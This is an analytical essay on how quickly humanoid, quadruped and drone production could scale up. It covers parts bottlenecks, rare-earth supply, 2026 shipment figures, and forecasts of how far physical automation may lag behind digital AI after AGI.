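Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers then spend most of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of rapid growth in humanoids and quadrupeds. The table gives the yearly production rates that Denain and Rivière consider possible by the end of 2030.

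| Type | Clearly within reach | Plausible | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The ranges for humanoids and quadrupeds are hard to reach together, because both robots use the same parts. The study's figures imply four planetary reducers per quadruped. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would need 120 million reducers a year, or 40 times current output, which is more than the most optimistic growth in reducer production would supply. At the lower ends of the plausible ranges, they would need about 21 times current output, which is within the study's estimate.

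The date of the surge is an assumption, not a forecast. If robots did not become good enough until 2032, most of the timetable would shift later, although reducer makers would have more time to expand.

The most important assumption is still that people run the whole scale-up. Robots could shorten it substantially only after manufacturers had built and deployed many of them, so they would help least with the first waves of production.

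### A billion robots a year

The writer Benjamin Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, gets a far higher number. He argues that the world could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps in under five years, by converting its car factories. His calculation uses weight. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If a converted factory could turn out half as much weight in robots as it did in cars, the total would be

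135 billion × 0.5 / 80 = 844 million robots a year,

which Todd rounds to a billion.

Todd offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and asks readers who know about manufacturing to check it. He thinks the scale-up would probably take much longer if robot makers couldn't use car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years even if output doubles every year.

One reader replied that cars are a poor comparison because they are relatively simple, while robots need precise small joints and long calibration. He thought large-scale production would take 20 years. The supply of planetary reducers supports his objection, since a billion humanoids would need 6 billion of them a year, or 2,000 times current output. A converted car plant would supply floor space, trained workers and some of the right suppliers, but not the reducers.

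Todd's growth rate, tenfold every year for five years, is also higher than in any of the wartime cases. Synthetic rubber output, the fastest to grow, rose by a factor of 4.65 a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take seven and a half years.

The strongest argument for Todd's estimate is that AI may do some of the work. He guesses that with help from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, production could scale up 2 to 10 times faster than it has historically. Even a twofold speed-up would cut the seven and a half years to under four. Denain and Rivière leave this possibility out of their analysis, so their lower figures are not evidence against it.

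The two estimates are closer in the early years than in their headline numbers. Todd's estimate starts at 10,000 robots a year and grows tenfold annually, reaching 10 million a year after three years. That is at the top of Epoch's plausible range, although Epoch starts from 200,000. Todd's estimate then requires another hundredfold increase in two years. Whether that is possible depends mainly on how quickly parts suppliers can expand and how much AI can help them.

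### Ten doublings at 20%

Todd also estimates how cheap robots could become. A learning curve describes how unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If a robot costs C₀ at first and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction r, then after n doublings it costs

C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ.

Todd starts with a cost of $100,000 per robot and assumes it falls 20% each time production doubles, as with solar energy. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the cost falls to $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $11,000. He counts doublings of yearly rather than cumulative production, but this makes little difference if growth is steady.

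The learning rate makes an enormous difference. Todd mentions estimates from 5% to 40% in other industries, and the table shows the effect these rates would have after ten doublings.

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 |
| 40% | $600 |

Robots might fall in price more slowly than solar panels did when they were new, because car and electronics makers already buy batteries, motors and cameras in enormous numbers. Making a thousand times as many humanoids would therefore add much less than ten doublings to the total production of those parts. Specialised actuators have more room to become cheaper, and McKinsey attributes 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts to actuators.

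The prices of quadruped robots suggest that faster declines are possible. According to Bethel and colleagues, Unitree cut its prices from $45,000 to under $2,000 in six years. If prices fell 20% with each doubling of output, a drop that large would take about 14 doublings, but world output doubled only four to five times, from a few thousand to 81,000. Prices must have fallen partly because the cheapest models are smaller and simpler.

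The starting price also depends on which robots are included. IDC's figures of $440 million in sales and 18,000 humanoids imply an average price of about $24,000, but many of those robots are too small for warehouse work. McKinsey puts the parts alone at $30,000 to $150,000 for a typical humanoid, so $100,000 is a fair starting point for a robot meant to replace a worker.

Todd thinks a humanoid could eventually cost about $2,000 to make. It contains about a tenth of the material in a car, which suggests a cost of $1,000, and he doubles this to allow for the difficulty of making precise parts. That assumes a kilogram of robot would cost only about twice as much to make as a kilogram of car. His case for enormous demand doesn't depend on costs falling that far. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Maintenance roughly doubles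 this, and electricity adds 3 cents. Running the AI could cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that cost to fall threefold each year.

### The cost of better hands

Epoch's parts list describes a robot of low to medium quality without very dexterous hands. Adding dexterous hands could change the limits on production considerably. Denain and Rivière count about 50 actuators in each hand of the latest Optimus, while McKinsey gives 50 for both hands together. Even with the lower figure, a humanoid would need about 72 reducers instead of 22 if each hand actuator needed its own. Finger reducers are also much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers may be unable to switch to making them.

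Denain and Rivière reply that warehouses and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that good software can do precise work with simple grippers. This is plausible for the first million robots, but less so for the surge in their scenario, which depends on robots that can do most manual tasks. If plumbing and wiring need better hands, the robots in greatest demand would also be the hardest to make.

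Manufacturers still make few dexterous robot hands. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink, which claims a leading position, has made over 15,000 in total, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). That is enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots.

### Magnets and export licences

Robots also need rare-earth magnets, which aren't on Epoch's list of limiting parts. The magnets make motors that are strong but small enough to fit inside a joint. The Metalnomist's *UBTech Humanoid Robot Growth Signals New Rare Earth Magnet Demand* (2026) puts the amount at 3.5 to 4 kg per humanoid. Neodymium and praseodymium give the magnets their strength, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep them working at high temperatures.

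The world makes enough magnets for Epoch's scenario but far too few for Todd's. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* calculates that 10 billion humanoids would use 186 times the world's yearly magnet output. At that rate, 10 million would use about 19% of a year's output, a large but not impossible share. Making a billion a year would take nearly 19 times the world's yearly output. Other magnets or motors could reduce the need, but Adamas Intelligence warns that they would increase demand for other materials such as copper.

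Until robots use that many magnets, trade restrictions are a more serious risk than a shortage. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that in 2024 China accounted for 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91% of the refining and 94% of the production of sintered permanent magnets, the type that matters most for robots. China's share of the production of these magnets was about 50% in 2005.

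China has used this position in its trade dispute with the United States. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. It announced much wider controls in October 2025, then paused them after a summit between the two presidents. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the pause now runs until 10 January 2027. The pause never covered the April licence requirement, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the separate ban on exports for American military use also remains.

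Licences have already affected robot production. McKinsey notes that Musk has publicly blamed magnet supply for problems with producing Optimus. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026) reports that the G7 wants no single country outside the group to control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets by 2030. Even if the G7 meets this goal, Western robot makers could still depend on China during most of the scale-up that Epoch describes.

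### How much of the supply chain is in China

Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that Chinese-developed quadrupeds made up nearly 70% of world sales in the same period. China has an advantage partly because its suppliers, assemblers and customers are in the same industrial clusters, so they can test and change a part quickly. Its electric-car industry also uses many of the same motors, magnets and bearings.

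American robot makers depend on these suppliers too. Bethel and colleagues write that no one currently makes humanoid actuators in the United States, even when American engineers design them. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds for sale because of fears about spying and supply. Bethel and colleagues accept these concerns but argue that subsidies for final assembly won't solve the problem while motors, gearing and batteries come from abroad. The American effort to expand domestic drone production began in 2020 and is still incomplete.

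Epoch's figures describe what the world could make if parts moved freely between countries. Under a trade conflict, China could probably expand production much as the study describes, while the United States and Europe would have to build both factories and suppliers. They also build more slowly, which would put them at least a year behind China, not counting the time needed to learn how to make the parts.

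### Shipments in 2026

Humanoid output has grown about as fast as Epoch expected, though the counts differ more than ever. TechNode gives 19,100 for the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. Two Chinese industry bodies claim far more for China alone. One counts over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the other counts over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The higher figures may include small or simple robots that the research firms leave out.

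Counterpoint's series is the most useful for checking the trend, because its total for 2025 was close to Epoch's 16,000. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, a doubling time of roughly seven months. Output would now have to double only about every ten months to reach the 200,000 a year that Epoch assumes for the end of 2027.

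Most of these robots still don't do the kind of work that would cause a surge in demand. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that firms rent out for shows. In the third quarter, theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth, while factory and warehouse projects were still trials.

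Small, cheap models could raise the totals further. The Chinese company PrimeBOT built 5,000 personal robots in two weeks in the autumn of 2026, a pace of about 130,000 a year, and sells them from about $3,000. This is good evidence that Chinese factories can expand quickly once a design is simple enough, but it doesn't show that they could do the same with a robot able to carry heavy boxes all day.

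Orders for robot arms have also picked up. American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that American and Canadian firms ordered 25% more robots in the third quarter than a year earlier. One strong quarter in one region is too little evidence to revise the eight-year doubling time.

Market forecasters don't expect a surge by 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids by then, and Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* cites a projection of 890,000. Today's reducer makers could supply almost enough for the first figure if they sold only to humanoid makers, and enough for the second if they also doubled their output. On these forecasts, manufacturing capacity would not be the main constraint on humanoids this decade.

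## How far physical automation may lag behind digital AI

Manufacturers could probably meet the demand that market forecasters expect this decade, so how far physical automation lags behind digital AI depends first on when robots become good enough for orders to surge. Estimates of the lag range from about a year to several decades. In AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, AI surpasses people at every cognitive task in December 2027, and factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* thinks that today's humanoids are nowhere near a working prototype, and that getting from one to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

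### Moravec's paradox

The oldest argument for a long lag is known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described how researchers found seeing and moving harder to automate than abstract reasoning. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. But when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, even the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large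 parts of the brain do these things very efficiently, and we overlook how hard it is to pick up a cup because everyone can do it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it in absolute terms.

Moravec expected faster computers to solve the problem. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that matching a whole human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. He thought robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals would appear between 2000 and 2010, and robots that could reason like people between 2030 and 2040.

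Robots still struggle to cook, but a lack of computing power doesn't explain why. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, estimate that a single modern AI chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is a hundred times Moravec's estimate for the brain and about equal to their own. The shortage of recorded physical experience is a better explanation.

The evolutionary argument is also a poor guide to how long the lag will last. Recognising objects is a skill that evolved long ago, yet computers became good at it once developers had enough labelled images. Moravec's paradox describes the order in which machines have acquired skills so far, but it gives no reason to expect a lag of thirty years rather than three.

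### Brooks on touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, gives a more specific reason for a long lag. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure rely heavily on videos of people using their hands, which don't record what the hands feel.

Developers expect this to work because neural networks learned speech, images and language from large amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data in each case. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Engineers modelled the structure of image networks on the visual system of animals. Language models receive text that another program has divided into words and parts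 of words. People had long known how to record speech, pictures and writing so that someone far away could understand them, but nobody has developed an equivalent way to record touch and play it back.

A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He also doubts that robots learn the right kind of skill. Most learn to choose each action from what their sensors show at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

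The match experiment shows that touch makes hands much faster, but the woman still lit the match. She could feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers, which many robots can't. Teleoperators are a closer comparison to robots because, by Brooks's own account, they get little or no sense of touch from the machine. Expert teleoperators still completed every attempt in the RoboDojo tests, so better control would have been enough for those tasks.

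Brooks also cites the Robot Olympics, a list of household challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, as evidence of what robots can't do. Physical Intelligence's robots have since completed several of the hardest challenges using only cameras, though not reliably. Brooks is therefore more convincing about how long it will take to make delicate work fast and reliable than about whether robots can do it without a sense of touch. His point about planning applies less to newer systems such as π0.7, where one network chooses the next subtask and another moves the arms.

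Brooks is sceptical about prices too. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real loads may be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall fourfold but not exponentially. For the slowest $200,000 robot in the earlier payback table, a fourfold price drop would cut the payback time, including upkeep, from 10.7 years to 2.7. Even if Brooks is right about prices, humanoids could therefore still spread widely once they worked.

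### Physical trials and old equipment

A programming model's code can be tested in seconds. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning. But a robot learning to pack boxes has to practise with real ones, which someone may have to empty before it can try again.

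Slow trials matter less if a company can run many at once. A claim of 99.9% reliability would be supported by 3,000 attempts without a failure. At a minute per attempt, that takes one robot 50 hours but 100 robots half an hour. Wear is harder to test this way. Agility assumes that a Digit robot lasts five years, and confirming this will take about five years however many robots are working at once. Engineers can put extra strain on parts to make them fail sooner, but they first need to know which parts fail in ordinary use.

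Robots also take time to spread once they work. The Asterisk participant compares humanoids with Waymo's driverless taxis, which basically work but will need years to replace most human-driven ones because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. Owners of existing factories may wait to buy robots until their old equipment wears out, as factory owners did with electric motors.

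The Asterisk estimate of 10 to 20 years is reasonable for an industry that grows quickly from a small base. If yearly humanoid output starts at 50,000, roughly the level of 2026, and doubles every year, manufacturers will have built 100 million after a little over ten years and a billion after about fourteen. If output doubles every nine months, they will reach these totals in about eight and eleven years. One of the main disagreements about the lag is whether the estimate would still hold with very capable AI in charge.

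### Whether AGI could operate robots from the start

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job would also have the skills to operate a robot, and would need only the machine itself. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation. He says that doing all remote jobs would require real-time control, spatial reasoning and an ability to predict how objects move.

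He thinks the machines are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Many jobs require dexterity only because the tools are made for human hands, and a factory could instead mount a drill directly on a robot arm.

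The success of teleoperators supports Binder's view of hardware, at least for tabletop tasks, but it doesn't show that the machines are fast or durable enough. PhAIL's teleoperators would have been quicker with their bare hands, and Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and long-lasting enough for industry. Factories can avoid some of these problems by redesigning the work, but then they take longer to adopt robots.

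His claim about control depends heavily on the word "every". Steering a robot from another room is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can steer a robot. But an AI that could do nearly all office work and still had trouble inserting a plug wouldn't count as AGI under this definition. Offices would then have changed before AGI arrived, and some of the lag in physical automation would come before AGI instead of after it.

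Current evidence only partly supports Binder's argument. GPT-6 Astra's results on the simulated RoboDojo tasks show that general ability can carry over to robots without special training. But Astra did badly on precision tasks, so general ability has not yet produced the fine control his argument requires.

Binder thinks robot production would take a few years to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions, while investors competed for scarce machinery and construction workers. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether full automation will happen this century, but a delay of that length matters to a government planning for the first five years after AGI.

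### Faster research and AI-directed workers

Optimists also expect digital AI to speed up the research that makes robots better. It can write control software, design parts and run simulations, but robots still have to try things out. If physical trials take up a share p of a project's time and AI does the rest k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / k).

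Suppose AI does everything except the trials ten times faster. If trials originally took up half of a project's time, the project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even if AI did the rest instantly, its speed would only double. If trials took up a tenth of the time, the project goes 5.3 times faster. A large speed-up therefore requires AI to reduce the number of trials or run more of them at once.

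AI 2027 includes a similar limit in software research. At one point in the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI think 50 times faster than people, but they speed up the discovery of better algorithms only about 50-fold because they lack enough computing power for experiments. For robots, Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that superintelligent researchers would still need real-world trials, but expect them to need far fewer than human experts do, because of better simulations and data from existing robots. Results so far support this expectation for simple skills, but much less for tasks that involve contact and friction, which simulations still model badly.

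AI could also direct people before robots are ready. In AI 2027, factory builders get detailed instructions from AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes AI-directed human labour as the first of three phases. The second is machines that can reproduce themselves, and the third is manufacturing with atomic precision.

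There are probably enough people to do the early work, since Epoch estimates that building and running plants for 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 160,000 people. Good instructions could help inexperienced workers do skilled jobs and catch mistakes early, but wouldn't make gear-cutting machines run faster. Guiding workers this way could bring robot production forward and perhaps raise output across the economy. It wouldn't end the physical lag, because people would still do most of the physical work.

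### Measured progress in software, driving and manipulation

METR has compared rates of progress across several kinds of task using the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and METR's earlier comparison put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months.

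| Kind of task | Doubling time in METR's 2025 comparison |
|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | Similar, from a much lower level |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | About 20 months |
| Robot manipulation | None reported in its findings |

A horizon grows eightfold in five years if it doubles every 20 months, and more than 600-fold if it doubles every 196 days. This comparison is the best available measurement of a physical skill lagging behind digital ones, but it has weaknesses. METR estimated the driving horizon from reports, collected by a website, of how far Tesla owners drove before they had to take over. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

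METR gathered scores on RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but its findings don't include a growth rate for manipulation. Scores on RoboDojo have improved rapidly, but they cover only a few months of 2026 and a few kinds of model, so they don't establish a growth rate either.

Computer use gives some reason to expect a shorter lag. In March 2025, the time horizon for computer-use tasks was about 50 times shorter than for programming and mathematics, but it was growing at a similar rate, so METR judged it to be only about two years behind. If robots progressed as fast, they could start far behind today's software and still catch up with it fairly soon. METR warns that it has examined few tasks with such short horizons and can't tell whether those horizons usually catch up or stagnate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically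 valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

These rates also give a rough range for how long it might take to make robots reliable. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which requires about 3.3 doublings of the time between failures. This would take about five and a half years at Tesla's pace and about 1.8 years at the long-run pace of software. The comparison is loose because METR's software measure tracks the length of tasks rather than the time between failures.

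### A six-year lag and a 34-year lag

The lag consists of four stages: controlling the robots, making them reliable, manufacturing them and getting firms to adopt them. To estimate the last two, we need a rough idea of how many robots it would take to do most physical work. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If half of them do mainly physical work, and a robot at human speed works 20 hours a day (two and a half shifts), then taking over half of that work requires

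1.75 billion × 0.5 / 2.5 = 350 million robots.

The table gives a fast and a slow case. Year 0 is when AI can do most cognitive work. The figures are illustrative, based on the estimates above.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Control: robots can do most manual tasks | Years 0 to 1 | Years 0 to 10 |
| Reliability: they rarely need help | Years 0.5 to 2.5 | Years 8 to 14 |
| Manufacture: makers build 350 million | Years 0 to 5 | Years 12 to 27 |
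| Adoption: robots do most physical work | Years 2 to 6 | Years 14 to 34 |
| Total lag | 6 years | 34 years |
| Total if no stages overlapped | 12 years | 51 years |

In the fast case, Binder is right that AGI can operate robots almost immediately, and reliability improves about as fast as software has. After two years, output reaches 10 million robots a year, which is faster than Denain and Rivière consider plausible with people in charge. Output then quadruples every year, a little slower than American tank production grew in the Second World War. In the slow case, robot control takes ten years, Brooks's minimum, although he was counting from 2025 rather than from AGI. Reliability improves at Tesla's pace. Manufacture takes 15 years, the middle of the Asterisk range, and adoption takes two decades, as it did for electric motors.

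Work on control and reliability can overlap because robots doing simple paid work collect data for harder jobs. Manufacture can start before either is complete if investors accept the risk, as Tesla's have with Optimus. A later design change, such as better hands, could make an early production line obsolete. Firms can put robots to work as soon as they leave the factory, so most adoption can overlap with manufacture. But few firms will order robots in large numbers until they are reliable, and that sequence is hard to change.

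The fast case seems to assume that manufacturing would grow too quickly. By its fifth year, factories would be making nearly 500 million robots a year. If these were humanoids, they would need more than nine times the world's present output of rare-earth magnets. Simpler machines built for particular jobs would use fewer scarce parts, as Binder expects, but someone would have to redesign the work around them.

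The slow case seems to allow too much time for solving robot control, since it assumes that AI able to do most cognitive work barely helps with robots. Manufacturers are also unlikely to wait twelve years before expanding. In a middle case, control takes four years to solve and orders then surge. If output reaches 10 million robots a year three years later, at the top of Epoch's plausible range, and doubles every year after that, manufacturers will have built 350 million by about year 12. Firms might need a few more years to put them all to good use. A worldwide lag of 12 to 15 years therefore seems more plausible than either extreme, though any of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two.

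A leading country could automate faster, because one with a tenth of the world's physical workers would need only 35 million robots. In the fast case, manufacturers would have built that many a little over three years after AGI. The lag also depends on when AGI arrives, because robots are improving in the meantime. Robotics will have had two years to progress if AGI arrives in 2028, but by 2045 robots may already do much of the physical work, and the remaining lag could then be short even if robotics advances slowly.

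### What AI 2027 assumed about robots

AI 2027 has a shorter lag than the fast case above. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the timetable as superintelligence by early 2028 and automation of most of the economy by about 2029. This lag is measured from AI far more capable than the AGI in the stage estimate, so the two aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as close to their single most likely course of events, but their median dates for AGI are somewhat later.

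The scenario assumes that superintelligent managers convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. The same speed-up would cut the time needed to refit an American car plant from today's six to ten months to five to nine weeks. AI might save much of the time firms spend planning and waiting for suppliers, but heavy equipment deliveries and worker training would be harder to shorten that much.

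A million robots a month sounds less extreme given that Kokotajlo and Lifland count every new kind of robot. In one of the scenario's two endings, they describe many of these as immobile and more like specialised machine tools. The world already makes about 2.75 million wheeled robots a month, mostly vacuum cleaners. But AI 2027 assumes that within about a year of superintelligence, factories can switch to advanced new designs and make 12 million of them a year, and no past case in the previous section comes close to that.

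Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that by 2027 companies such as Tesla will have large fleets of robots to learn from. Companies are collecting more data than ever, but Tesla has barely begun production and the world's humanoid fleet is still small. If superintelligence arrived on the scenario's schedule, it would start with fewer robots than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

AI 2027's forecast for robots could be wrong even if its forecast for software is right. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to AI progress, such as limited computing power, from obstacles to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories and satisfy regulators. In the scenario, better researchers overcome the first kind by getting more out of the same computing power, but this doesn't make factories faster to build. If digital AI does advance as quickly as the scenario predicts,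 physical automation may lag further behind, because robotics will have had less time to develop before AGI.

### How definitions change forecast dates

AI forecasting questions often differ greatly in how much physical work they involve. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. Its "weakly general" question has no robotic requirement, while its question on the "first general AI system" requires the system to assemble a model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines could outperform people at every task, and separately when machines could fully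 automate every occupation.

| Question | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Very little | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, every task | All of it | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | All of it | 2116 |

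The Metaculus medians are from July 2026. The institute's medians are from its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

Subtracting one date from another doesn't give a reliable estimate of the physical lag, because the questions differ in too many ways. The two Metaculus dates are just over four years apart, but the stricter question also has harder written tests. The institute requires much less physical work than the stricter Metaculus question but gets a date 15 to 18 years later. However, it also sets a far higher cognitive standard and asked different people. Building a model car is also a modest test of robotics. Only one machine has to do it, so the date includes part of the control stage but none of the time needed to manufacture and install millions of robots.

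The AI Impacts answers are even harder to interpret, because the median date for machines being able to do every occupation is 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the gap probably comes from how people respond to the wording. Both questions are about when machines could do the work, not when employers would use them, so even the 2116 date leaves out the time adoption would take.

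More specific questions avoid some of these problems. In mid-October 2026, Metaculus listed several robotics questions from a series with Epoch AI. The median forecaster expected commercially available robots to build IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030, and general-purpose robots to build a small house by August 2032. Only 32, 23 and 16 people, respectively, had made these forecasts. Epoch gave robotic furniture assembly its lowest grade in February 2026, so the first date implies a lot of progress in under four years.

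The house forecast is also hard to reconcile with the older question. Its date is two months earlier than the older question's date for an AI that can, among other requirements, assemble a model car, although building a house is far harder for a robot. Either the robotics forecasters are more optimistic than the roughly 1,900 people who answered the older question, or most of those people think robot assembly won't be the last requirement that AI meets.

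Forecasts of robot prices have become more optimistic. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* stood at 74% in July 2026, up from 45% in October 2025, for a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under $20,000. Such a robot might still be unreliable, but more people could afford to test it.

Forecasts of humanoid robot sales still differ greatly, even for the next few years. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million humanoids for household work would be sold before 2031. The higher of the two market forecasts in the previous section is for yearly shipments to rise from 54,000 in 2026 to 890,000 in 2030. If they grow at a constant rate, manufacturers will ship about 1.7 million humanoids in those five years for all uses combined.

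## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

Once robots can do most physical work, they can also build mines, power stations, factories and more robots. Production then no longer depends on the number of human workers, so an economy could put much of its output into expanding itself. Recent estimates suggest that such an economy could double in size about once a year, whereas physical output now takes a few decades to double.

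*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. It considers nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and does not find them decisive. The estimates below cover only how quickly machines could make more machines.

### Directed workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

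*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the speed of each of the three stages mentioned earlier.

For the first stage, in which AI directs human workers, they multiply three rough gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers become as productive as the best ones | about 2× |
| Firms become as well run as the best ones | about 3× |
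| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2× |
| All three together | about 10× |

The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* adds that this could happen within a few years. The estimate is probably too high, because the gains overlap. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers and own newer machines. Twice as many workers would also need more tools. Damon Binder's figures, discussed below, imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double what the existing machines produce. A tenfold increase would therefore require much more equipment, which takes time to build.

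Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, so that together the factories can reproduce the whole network. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself. They estimate in two ways how long the network would take to reproduce itself with today's physical technology.

One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of robot labour, and think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, giving a doubling time of a year or less.

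The other way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a robot earns back its cost. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year takes five months. But robots could not double in number that fast without new factories, and building factories in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost. These adjustments are as large as the result, and Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

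The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things from very small parts. Smaller organisms tend to reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest doubling time machines might eventually reach. These organisms show that such fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't show that anything so small could build a power station.

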